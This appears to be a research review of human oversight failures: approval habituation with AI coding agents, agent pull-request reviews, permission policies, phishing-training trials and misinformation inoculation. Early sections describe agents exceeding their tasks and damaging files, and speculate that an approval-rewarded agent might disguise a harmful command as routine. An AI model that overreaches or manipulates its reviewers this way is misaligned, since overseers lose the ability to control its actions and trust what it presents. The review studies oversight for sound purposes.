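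*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. About half mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and about half mentioned changes beyond what they had asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Some of that difference must come from how often each problem occurs, but the difference also fits the high rejection rate for plans. Developers may reject plans often because they know best what they wanted and a bad plan can waste an afternoon.

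Judging a command takes different knowledge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough to decide, and a few reports had both problems. A user may be paying full attention and still approve a command whose effects the prompt doesn't show. Missing information can't explain much of the tester study, however, because the dangerous commands there were meant to be obvious.

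Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its commands with the same care. Among those in Wu and colleagues' survey who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes less often approved destructive commands or access to secret files without a close look. These are self-reports, but they suggest that people see the code as what they need to check and the approval prompts as an obstacle to getting it.

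### How people explain their own clicking

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners before running their survey, and habituation was only one of the explanations they heard. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Others relied on a sandbox, which gave them a reason to look less closely.

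In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Such selective checking would let people safely skim other requests if it worked well, but the testers did not manage it, even though their prompts contained commands that should have stood out at a glance. The testers were different people in a different setting, so their failure doesn't prove that the practitioners surveyed were wrong about themselves, but it is a reason not to rely on people's reports of their own attention.

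Some people skip the check on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), another interview study, described approving commands without checking them when they were rushing, and some chose not to evaluate low-priority work. Skipping the check can be a sensible use of time for a script that the developer will delete tomorrow. Salerno and colleagues conclude from such accounts that a system that learns permissions from past clicks should not treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

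Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that a developer who has read about an agent deleting a database may still approve the next command without reading it.

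### Reviewers who approve more over time

People who review an agent's finished code face a slower version of the same task. On the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests. From the early half of each person's reviews to the late half, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

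The researchers also pooled everyone's reviews, sorted them by the reviewer's experience, and compared the first tenth with the last. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. People with long records may dominate the last tenth, so the smaller rise between each person's early and late halves is the safer estimate.

Reviewers may have approved the agents' code because they had learned it was good, rather than out of habit. Yu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in several ways. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the work had not obviously become easier to approve. Approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January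 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

These findings don't rule out earned trust. Each person's review count rises with the date, so the data can only weakly separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Some reviewers may also choose the agent's tasks and learn with practice which ones it does well. Their approvals would then rise with experience, only for agents, because the code they received had improved.

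Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments, arguing that people who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code as closely. But a comment is usually a question or an objection, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The time to review doesn't settle the question either. The typical wait between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects a longer queue more than slower reading. The researchers favor habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, without which nobody can tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

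### Rules that users write in advance

If people decide poorly when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better to decide beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

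One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the others to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
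|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model first, then user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those with the model, although the second difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. This was mostly because they had postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when the prompt appeared. Yan compared some of these decisions with what participants had said before the task. In 56 cases, they had said the assistant should never take the action but then set the category to "ask". They approved the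 action in 24 of those cases.

These results do not fit well with a simple theory of approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention declines with every prompt, and finds that safety is highest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they let more overreach through. This can't simply be because their rules filtered out the easy refusals, since the comparison counts all seven overreaching actions for everyone. But 18 decisions in a little over two minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and the experiment was not designed to measure fatigue.

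The rarity of overreach does not explain the approvals either. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, as were seven of every ten prompts in the group with the model, yet people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 84% of that group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. The comparison is also limited because Yan added participants to the group with its own rules after random assignment had ended, and because nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

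People asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The first group saw prompts that described each action in plain language, encountered bad actions often and worked in a short session. Any of these conditions could explain the gap, as could the difference between an unwanted purchase and a destructive command.

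### How close this comes to a test of habituation

Anthropic's testers saw similar approval boxes many times with no bad consequence, and their detection fell, as the theory of habituation predicts. Of the evidence on judging AI actions, this study is the closest to the research on security warnings. But it measured only clicks, and it had no check for tiredness like the new screenshots in the scanner experiment. Tiredness could therefore also explain the fall, as could the rarity of what the testers were meant to detect.

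An experiment could test whether habituation or rarity is the cause. Researchers could give some testers prompts whose appearance keeps changing, and give others a day's break before the dangerous command. If habituation is responsible, both should help, as they did in the app store experiment. A third group could see a short run of obviously dangerous commands and be told after each one whether they had decided correctly. Caruso and colleagues describe search experiments in which people were more willing to report rare targets after a short run of frequent ones with feedback. If this training helped testers more than a new prompt design did, rarity would be the better explanation.

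Even a clean result would apply most directly to people approving commands, because they see a similar box each time. People who read a chatbot's answers or review pull requests see new text each time. Their attention may also fade, but a fading response to one repeated image would not be enough to explain it.

Nobody had optimized the dangerous commands to win approval, either. The vendor made them plain, and most testers still let them through, so the study shows how far attention can fail without any deception. An agent rewarded in training for getting approvals might present a harmful command as routine and add a reassuring explanation. That would make little difference to the testers who weren't reading, but it could fool some of the few who were.

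## Phishing training tested on hospital and company staff

Employers usually respond with training when their staff let dangerous commands or emails through. Training against phishing is easy to test, because an employer can send its staff harmless phishing emails and count the clicks. In embedded training, anyone who clicks immediately sees a short lesson, on the theory that people learn best from a mistake they have just made. Early studies, many of them with volunteers in laboratories, found that this worked. In large randomized trials at workplaces, the benefit was small or absent, and in one trial the training made people more likely to click.

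### The UC San Diego Health trial

UC San Diego Health, a medical center, tested embedded training on 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. It sent every employee one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023 and counted clicking the link as a failure. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

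The medical center randomly divided its staff into five groups of up to about 3,950 people. After clicking, the control group saw only an error page that did not mention phishing. The other four groups saw a lesson, either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each had a general version and a version about the email the person had just clicked. The order of the emails also varied within each group, because an email that was easy to spot as phishing could otherwise have made it look as if people had learned something if everyone received it late in the year.

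Averaged across the emails, the trained groups failed about 12% of the time and the control group just under 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5%. With so many people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit is small. For every 1,000 such emails, training would prevent about 17 clicks, and about 120 would still happen. None of the four lessons was clearly better than the others.

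The error page may have made some people in the control group suspicious, so training might show a slightly larger benefit if compared with no feedback at all. The trial also counted only clicks, which could have fallen because trained staff were warier of all email.

All employees also had to take a yearly online security course, much of it about phishing and similar tricks. Due dates were spread across the year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished the course with people who had taken it many months earlier. If the course helped but its effect faded, as earlier research suggested, people who had just finished it should have failed less often. The researchers found no significant difference, and the odds of failing were actually 0.2% lower for each extra 30 days since the course. However, the study had no group that had never taken the course, so it could not have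 detected a benefit that lasts for years.

### The email mattered more than the training

Failure rates ranged from 1.8% for an email about a suspended Outlook account to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. This difference of 29 percentage points is about 17 times the average difference that training made. The table compares the control group with the four trained groups on seven of the ten emails.

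| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Compromised login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrollment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut failures on the compromised-login email by about two-thirds, but few people fell for that email anyway. It made almost no difference to the vacation email, which fooled the most people. The size of the range depends on which emails the medical center used, so another employer would find a different one. But phishers also choose their emails, and one who switched from account warnings to vacation notices would gain far more clicks than the training prevented.

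Unlike Ho and colleagues, Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, graded the difficulty of their emails in advance. They used the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Raters look for cues that give an email away, such as spelling mistakes and suspicious links, and judge how well its story fits the recipient's work. An email with few cues and a good fit counts as hard to detect.

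The study covered 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Some watched video lectures, others watched the lectures and did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until the study was over. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy-to-spot emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Across all three levels, 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of the control group clicked, a difference that was not statistically significant.

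This is weaker evidence against training than the paper's title suggests. The control group had only 462 people, because the company needed most employees to complete their annual training on time. By a rough calculation, the true click rate of trained staff could be from about two percentage points lower than the control group's to more than three points higher. That range includes a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

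Training might have helped with the hard emails, since its estimated effect was nine to ten points more favorable on them than on easy ones. But if the control group received the same mix of emails as everyone else, only about 170 of its members got a hard one, so the estimate is uncertain. The UC San Diego Health results show no such pattern.

Attackers can now use AI to write convincing emails in bulk, without the bad grammar that used to give many phishing emails away. Rozema and Davis question whether the Phish Scale will still be useful for these emails, and whether training can prepare people to recognize them.

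### Few people saw a lesson, and fewer finished it

Embedded training teaches only the people who fail a phishing simulation. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of recipients failed a typical simulation, so the other 90% got no lesson, though passing one simulation didn't mean they would pass the next. About 10% of staff had clicked at least once after the first month, and 56% had by the eighth. That is close to the two-thirds expected if everyone had been equally likely to fail, so failures were spread widely among staff.

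When people did see a lesson, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People closed between 37% and 51% of sessions immediately, depending on the lesson, although script-blocking software may have caused some of these zero-second readings. They completed only 24% of the lessons. The four trained groups received roughly 120,000 emails in total and completed about 3,700 lessons, or one for every 33 emails.

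Staff completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so fatigue alone doesn't explain why they left so many unfinished. Ho and colleagues think the more likely reason is that staff regard security as secondary to their work.

Results for interactive lessons look more encouraging: among people who had seen one, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had completed none. The lessons may not explain this difference, because people chose whether to finish them, and conscientious people may be more likely both to finish and to read email carefully. Ho and colleagues reply that conscientiousness should produce the same difference for static lessons, but people who completed those did no better than people who didn't.

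That is a reasonable argument, but finishing an interactive lesson took more effort. People had to answer every question, whereas the static page only had a button at the end. Completion rates were 16% and 24% for the two interactive lessons, compared with 33% and 24% for the static ones. The people who finished an interactive lesson may therefore have been more careful to begin with.

The random assignment doesn't show whether finishing an interactive lesson helps. The interactive and static groups failed at almost the same rate, but so few people finished the lesson that even a real 19% benefit for those who did would barely have changed the group's average. A better test would randomly require some people to finish the lesson and compare everyone in that group with everyone else.

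Completing more lessons did not seem to help further. Each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. The lessons did not necessarily do harm, because only people who keep failing can complete several. The researchers adjusted for earlier failures, but this may not have removed all of the difference between these people and their colleagues.

### A trial in which training backfired

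Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, had already found a worse result at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 people. Half were in a training group. When people in this group took a dangerous step, such as entering a password, they were shown a page of advice that they did not have to read.

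The training group clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times, or on roughly 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails. Similar numbers of people in both halves never fell for an email or did so only once. The gap came from people who clicked on two or more emails, who numbered 801 in the training group and 647 in the other half. We would expect this if the training page itself did the harm, because nobody saw it before failing.

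The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

The same trial found that warnings worked much better. People whose simulated phishing emails carried no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning above the email and 1,289 times for those who saw a detailed one. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant. However, the company put these warnings only on simulated phishing emails, so none of them were false alarms. In normal use, a filter would also flag some genuine emails, and people might learn to ignore its warnings, as they do with browser warnings that are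 often wrong.

### Reminders and lessons

A lesson after a failed test also tells people that they failed, which alone might make them more careful. To separate this effect from that of the lesson's content, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, ran an experiment with 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Each employee received three simulated phishing emails over about six weeks and failed a test by entering login details on the fake website.

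People in one group saw a lesson as soon as they failed. A second group got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. A third group got both, and the control group heard nothing. The table covers people who failed at least once.

| Response to a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
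| Lesson | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Lesson and warning email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The lesson and the warning email each worked better than no response, and combining them was not significantly better than using either alone. The benefit of the lesson alone depends mostly on very few people, since one person in that group failed all three tests, compared with ten in the control group.

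Lain and colleagues conclude that the periodic reminder helps people and that the lesson's content adds little. But nobody in the experiment received a plain reminder. The warning email contained a threat and went to the person's manager, so people may have become more careful because they didn't want to get into trouble.

The researchers' interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, support their explanation. Most remembered seeing the lesson, but almost none had read it, because they had no time or already knew what had happened. The few who had read it said they already knew its rules, yet they had failed all three tests. Several employees blamed the amount of email they received. Some had mistaken the page for a company tool that had just stopped a real attack, which fits the earlier idea of a false sense of security.

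If the benefit comes from people being more alert, it should fade. That may be why the two experiments had conflicting results. The emails averaged almost two months apart in the first, perhaps long enough for a reminder to wear off, but came about two weeks apart in the second.

Making the lesson mandatory for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement, although only about 20 people in the group that received only warning emails had failed that often. In a larger study from 2019, a hospital required training for employees who had clicked on at least five simulated phishing emails. This training also had little effect on how often they clicked, according to a review of the research in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

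### The case for training

The best recent evidence for training comes from a program that made it mandatory. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company. The company sent each person up to ten simulated phishing emails during 2024, and anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the mandatory training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

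But the study had no untrained control group, so the decline could have other causes. No one received the same email twice, and failure rates for the 31 emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could easily halve the overall rate. Tóth and colleagues found that failures fell at a similar pace for emails with different emotional appeals, which is some evidence against this explanation. They also found that in hiring periods new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. Training may explain this difference, but new employees also know less about what a normal company email looks like.

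The study also reports that people who failed and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. This appears to come from a different finding, that about 70% of people who failed once never failed again. If everyone were equally susceptible and nobody learned anything, about 78% of people who failed once would never fail again, given ten emails each and the study's average failure rate of 5.1%.

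Other evidence also favors training. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) found that employees clicked less often in the later phases of a long program. Koning and Bullee, who study training against social engineering, cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a medium-sized benefit. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a 2020 study found that people were better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones right after training and four months later, but not after six months. That study is stronger evidence than a fall in clicks because it measured whether people could tell the two apart.

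People clearly learn something from training. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a large average effect of 1.02 standard deviations on knowledge, attitudes and other things that may lead to safer behavior. The average effect on behavior itself was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The behavior figure comes from studies that compared separate groups of people, according to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog.

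The interval includes both no benefit and a large benefit, so Prümmer and colleagues overstate the result when they see "a clear inability" of current training to change behavior. Still, the gap between knowledge and behavior fits the interviews with employees who could recite the rules but had failed every test.

Results from one workplace may not hold at another. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analyzed more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organizations and found marked differences between industries. The large trials also mostly tested the brief online training companies commonly buy, so an hour with a good instructor might work better. But in the trials with randomly chosen control groups, common forms of training produced at most a modest benefit. Ho and colleagues suggest that organizations may get more for their money from technical protections such as security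 keys.

### Reports that protect other people

Employees can help protect one another from phishing even if many of them fall for it. In their first trial, Lain and colleagues also gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. If one person reports a phishing email early enough, the company can remove it before others open it.

Only about 29% of the trial's participants ever reported an email, but that was enough to detect phishing quickly. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of an email's arrival, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Rozema and Davis found a smaller advantage from reporting. Of 17 simulated emails that drew both reports and clicks, about half were reported before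 anyone clicked.

Reports were 68% accurate on average, but that figure seems to include the simulated phishing emails. Of 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the exercise, about 82% were harmless or spam. An automatic filter handled most of them, leaving 689 for IT staff to decide, about 1.5 a day. In the last five months, the reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns that had sent 28,830 emails to the company.

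Employees kept reporting emails at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. People who were told that a report had been correct went on to report more, but the comparison was not entirely fair. Only people who had reported at least one malicious or simulated email could get that feedback, while the comparison group also included people who had reported only legitimate ones.

### People who are paid to rate AI outputs

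Training should be more useful to paid AI raters than to hospital staff. Raters know that any answer might be wrong, and checking it is their job, so a lesson doesn't distract them from patients or email. Their employer can also make them finish a course before they start, which would remove two of the main problems at UC San Diego Health, where few people saw a lesson and fewer finished it. This makes raters more like the laboratory volunteers who learned from training. But someone who approves an agent's commands while trying to finish a project is more like the hospital staff.

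Raters also get far more practice than the hospital employees, who each received eight simulated emails in eight months. A rater might judge that many answers in a morning. But practice alone may not be enough. Koning and Bullee write that people improve a skill by repeating it while someone assesses them and gives detailed feedback. An employer can do this for raters by including some answers that experts have already checked and telling them when they get one wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, this kind of feedback made people much less likely to go along with an unreliable assistant.

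However, these checks mainly teach raters to catch errors the experts can catch. When nobody knows whether an answer is right, the employer can only tell raters whether they agreed with one another, which could reinforce mistakes they all make.

The large differences in click rates between phishing emails are probably the most important finding for AI raters, because they suggest that a convincing error can fool someone who is paying attention. The comparison is imperfect, since hospital staff may have clicked on the vacation email because they cared about their time off, and a rater rarely has such a personal interest in an answer. The Phish Scale results are more comparable, and suggest that people are fooled more often by messages that have few visible flaws and fit what they expect. Training a model on human approval can give its wrong answers the same two traits.

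Suppose a course lowers the share of wrong answers that raters approve from 15% to 13%, but a new model then makes errors that fool them twice as often. The raters will approve 26% of the new model's wrong answers. Their employer may not notice if it keeps testing them on an older model's errors. Companies can make the same mistake by testing staff with easy phishing emails, which produce reassuringly low click rates. A fair test of raters would therefore need to include errors from the current model.

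Reporting could also work for AI outputs when several raters see the same answer. A developer could ask an expert to examine any answer that even one rater flagged, instead of accepting the majority's verdict. This would take time, since many of the flags would be wrong, as most of the reports of real emails were. It also wouldn't catch an error that fooled every rater.

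## Whether lessons in spotting manipulation make people discerning or only suspicious

Phishing trials that count only clicks can't show whether a lesson improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious. Misinformation researchers have better data on this, because many of them ask people to judge true news as well as false. They disagree about which effect one popular kind of lesson has.

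Psychologists call this kind of lesson inoculation, or prebunking. The idea comes from William McGuire's work in the 1960s. He proposed that exposure to a weakened form of an argument should help people resist the full version, much as a vaccine protects against a disease. Newer lessons teach the techniques of manipulation instead of rebutting particular claims, in the hope of protecting people against false stories that nobody has written yet.

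In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player spreads fake news. Players gain followers by using six techniques, including impersonating people, using emotional language and inventing conspiracy theories, and lose if their credibility falls to zero. People have played it more than a million times. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Other lessons are short videos that explain a technique, such as presenting two options as if there were no others, and give an example.

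### Why lower trust in false news is not enough

Researchers usually test such a game by asking people to rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Ratings of false headlines tend to fall, but if ratings of true headlines fall just as much, the players have only become more suspicious.

Some early studies gave little attention to whether training also makes people distrust true headlines. According to *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), one team collected ratings of true headlines but did not report them, and another left them out of its main analysis. In a supplement, Maertens (2020) reports that average trust in true headlines fell from 5.71 to 5.30 among 58 people who played the game Bad News, but calls this measure unreliable because it rests on so few headlines.

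The difference between people's average ratings of true and false headlines can also be a misleading measure of discernment, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. Higham used to mark essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%, and had to lower his marks after moving to Britain, where it was about 62%. He thought no less of the essays, but he needed a better essay to justify the same mark. People who rate headlines can become stricter in the same way, and this can change the difference between their average ratings even if they are no better at telling true from false.

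In the paper's worked example, three people are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. For each of them, the two kinds of headline differ by one standard deviation in how true they seem. But because they use the rating scale differently, the gap between their average ratings of true and false headlines varies. It is 1.00 points for someone who spreads their ratings across the scale, 1.18 for a stricter person, and 2.18 for someone who gives mostly 1s and 7s.

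Higham and colleagues recommend measuring discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC, which uses only the order of the ratings, not their size. AUC is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d′, AUC doesn't assume that both kinds of item follow equally wide bell curves.

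The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In one experiment with 1,216 players of Bad News, ratings fell for both true and false headlines but further for false ones, so the original researchers concluded that discernment had improved. Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the AUC had gone from 0.82 to 0.83, a difference that could easily be chance, while the players had clearly become stricter.

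### Three reanalyses with different answers

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had already applied this method to five published studies of Bad News and Go Viral!. The table gives some of their results. The bias score runs from −1, for someone who rates everything as true, to +1, for someone who rates everything as false.

| Group | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
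| Bad News, first large study | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, smaller trial | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control group in that trial | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, large study | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, smaller trial | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group in that trial | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Players became more inclined to call any headline false in seven of the eight comparisons that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made, by between 0.27 and 1.40 standard deviations. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones hardly changed. It rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the first large study, but the true headlines there came from major news events that many people would have known about, while the researchers had invented the false ones. In the smaller trial of Go Viral!, the control group,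 who had played Tetris, also got better at telling true headlines from false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games led players to answer "false" more often to all news and did not improve their ability to tell true from false.

Their data are still consistent with a small benefit. The AUC did not fall in any of the eight comparisons, and in seven it rose by between 0.01 and 0.03. Some groups had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect a change that small. If the gain is real, then out of 100 pairs of headlines, one true and one false, players put at most three more pairs in the right order.

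Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that both games and videos consistently made people more discerning, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, also ran the first large study of Bad News.

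A third team sided mostly with the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares several kinds of lesson at once, including pairs that no experiment has tested against each other. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people. In the main analysis in its supplement, the estimated effect of inoculation on d′ is 0.002, practically zero, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.14. Inoculation also made people stricter by about 0.10 standard deviations. For a neutral judge with a d′ of 1.5, that would mean rejecting about three more of every 100 false headlines and three more of every 100 true ones.

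### Why the answers differ

The teams chose different studies. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the open data and preregistration of Simchon and colleagues' work but notes that all 33 experiments came from their own extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize after the lesson, adding more of them won't remove it. In the network meta-analysis, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation alone, while 5,015 had received media literacy lessons, so it provides weaker evidence about inoculation than about media literacy.

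Experiments by other groups have been less favorable to inoculation. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham and colleagues found that the game made people stricter but had little if any effect on their ability to tell credible news from misinformation. Stafford also cites an independent study from 2024 in which people became more skeptical without becoming better judges. An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), did report better discernment, but it did not use signal detection theory, and only 12 of its 42 studies measured discernment.

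The choice of headlines can also make training look more or less effective than it is. After playing Bad News, 1,002 people in India were better at telling true headlines from false by 0.45 standard deviations, an unusually large gain. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterward, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the same headlines with 150 people of Indian nationality but reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. The average AUC, a measure of how well people told true headlines from false, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

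But easier headlines may not explain the original result, because in the new study even people who saw the sets in the original order did not improve. The samples also differed, and Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. Each set had only two true headlines, so one odd headline could shift the average a lot. In another experiment, players became stricter by 0.39 standard deviations on one set of headlines and by only 0.07 on another.

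Statistical choices also matter. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates each experiment's effect partly from the others, so several small gains that could each be due to chance can together provide good evidence of a real effect. The network meta-analysis instead converted ratings into "true" or "false" judgments. The middle of a 7-point scale is neither, so the researchers treated those ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing answers, losing about 28% of participants overall. This probably affected research on Bad News in particular, because it uses a 7-point scale. People who never choose the middle may judge differently from those who do.

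Researchers still dispute whether inoculation slightly improves discrimination and whether it makes people more suspicious of everything. The evidence for added suspicion looks fairly strong for the games in the first reanalysis, but Simchon and colleagues did not find added suspicion in their larger collection. An experiment with many matched headlines, run by researchers with no stake in either answer, would help. The critics have a stake too, because they have developed a rival lesson.

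### Learning from examples instead of warning signs

Players might get little better at telling true news from false because the techniques they learn to spot also appear in true news. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable outlets. About 52% evoked negative feelings and 30% positive ones, so a reader who treated emotion as a warning sign would have doubted most of them. People also seldom use such rules. In an earlier study, participants reported using a rule they could describe for only 6% of their judgments, yet they did much better than chance at telling true headlines from false ones.

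The rival lesson therefore uses labeled examples of true and false headlines instead of a list of warning signs. People study the examples, then classify other headlines and learn immediately whether they were right. In three experiments with 1,135 people, the results varied with the design of the training. The first found weak evidence that people got better at telling true headlines from false ones. In the second, the researchers added badges for good performance and the effect shrank, perhaps because the headlines got harder and people could see themselves doing worse. In the third, they put the hard headlines first and found strong evidence of improvement.

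Adding feedback exercises to Bad News also seems to help, although Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible. In the network meta-analysis, only a financial incentive clearly improved discrimination, raising d′ by 0.20 and leaving strictness about the same. Apparently some people could already judge better but hadn't made the effort. A bonus for accuracy might also improve the judgments of paid raters of AI outputs, at least on answers their employer can check.

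### Cautious people can still be fooled

Two online experiments published in 2016 applied the same measures to phishing. Participants either judged whether emails were phishing or decided what to do with them. They behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were poor at detecting phishing. Their performance showed no clear difference when they were told how common phishing was. People who thought mistakes would have worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, and more confident people were more willing. These are correlations, but they suggest that teaching people about the damage phishing can do might make them more cautious but no better at detecting it.

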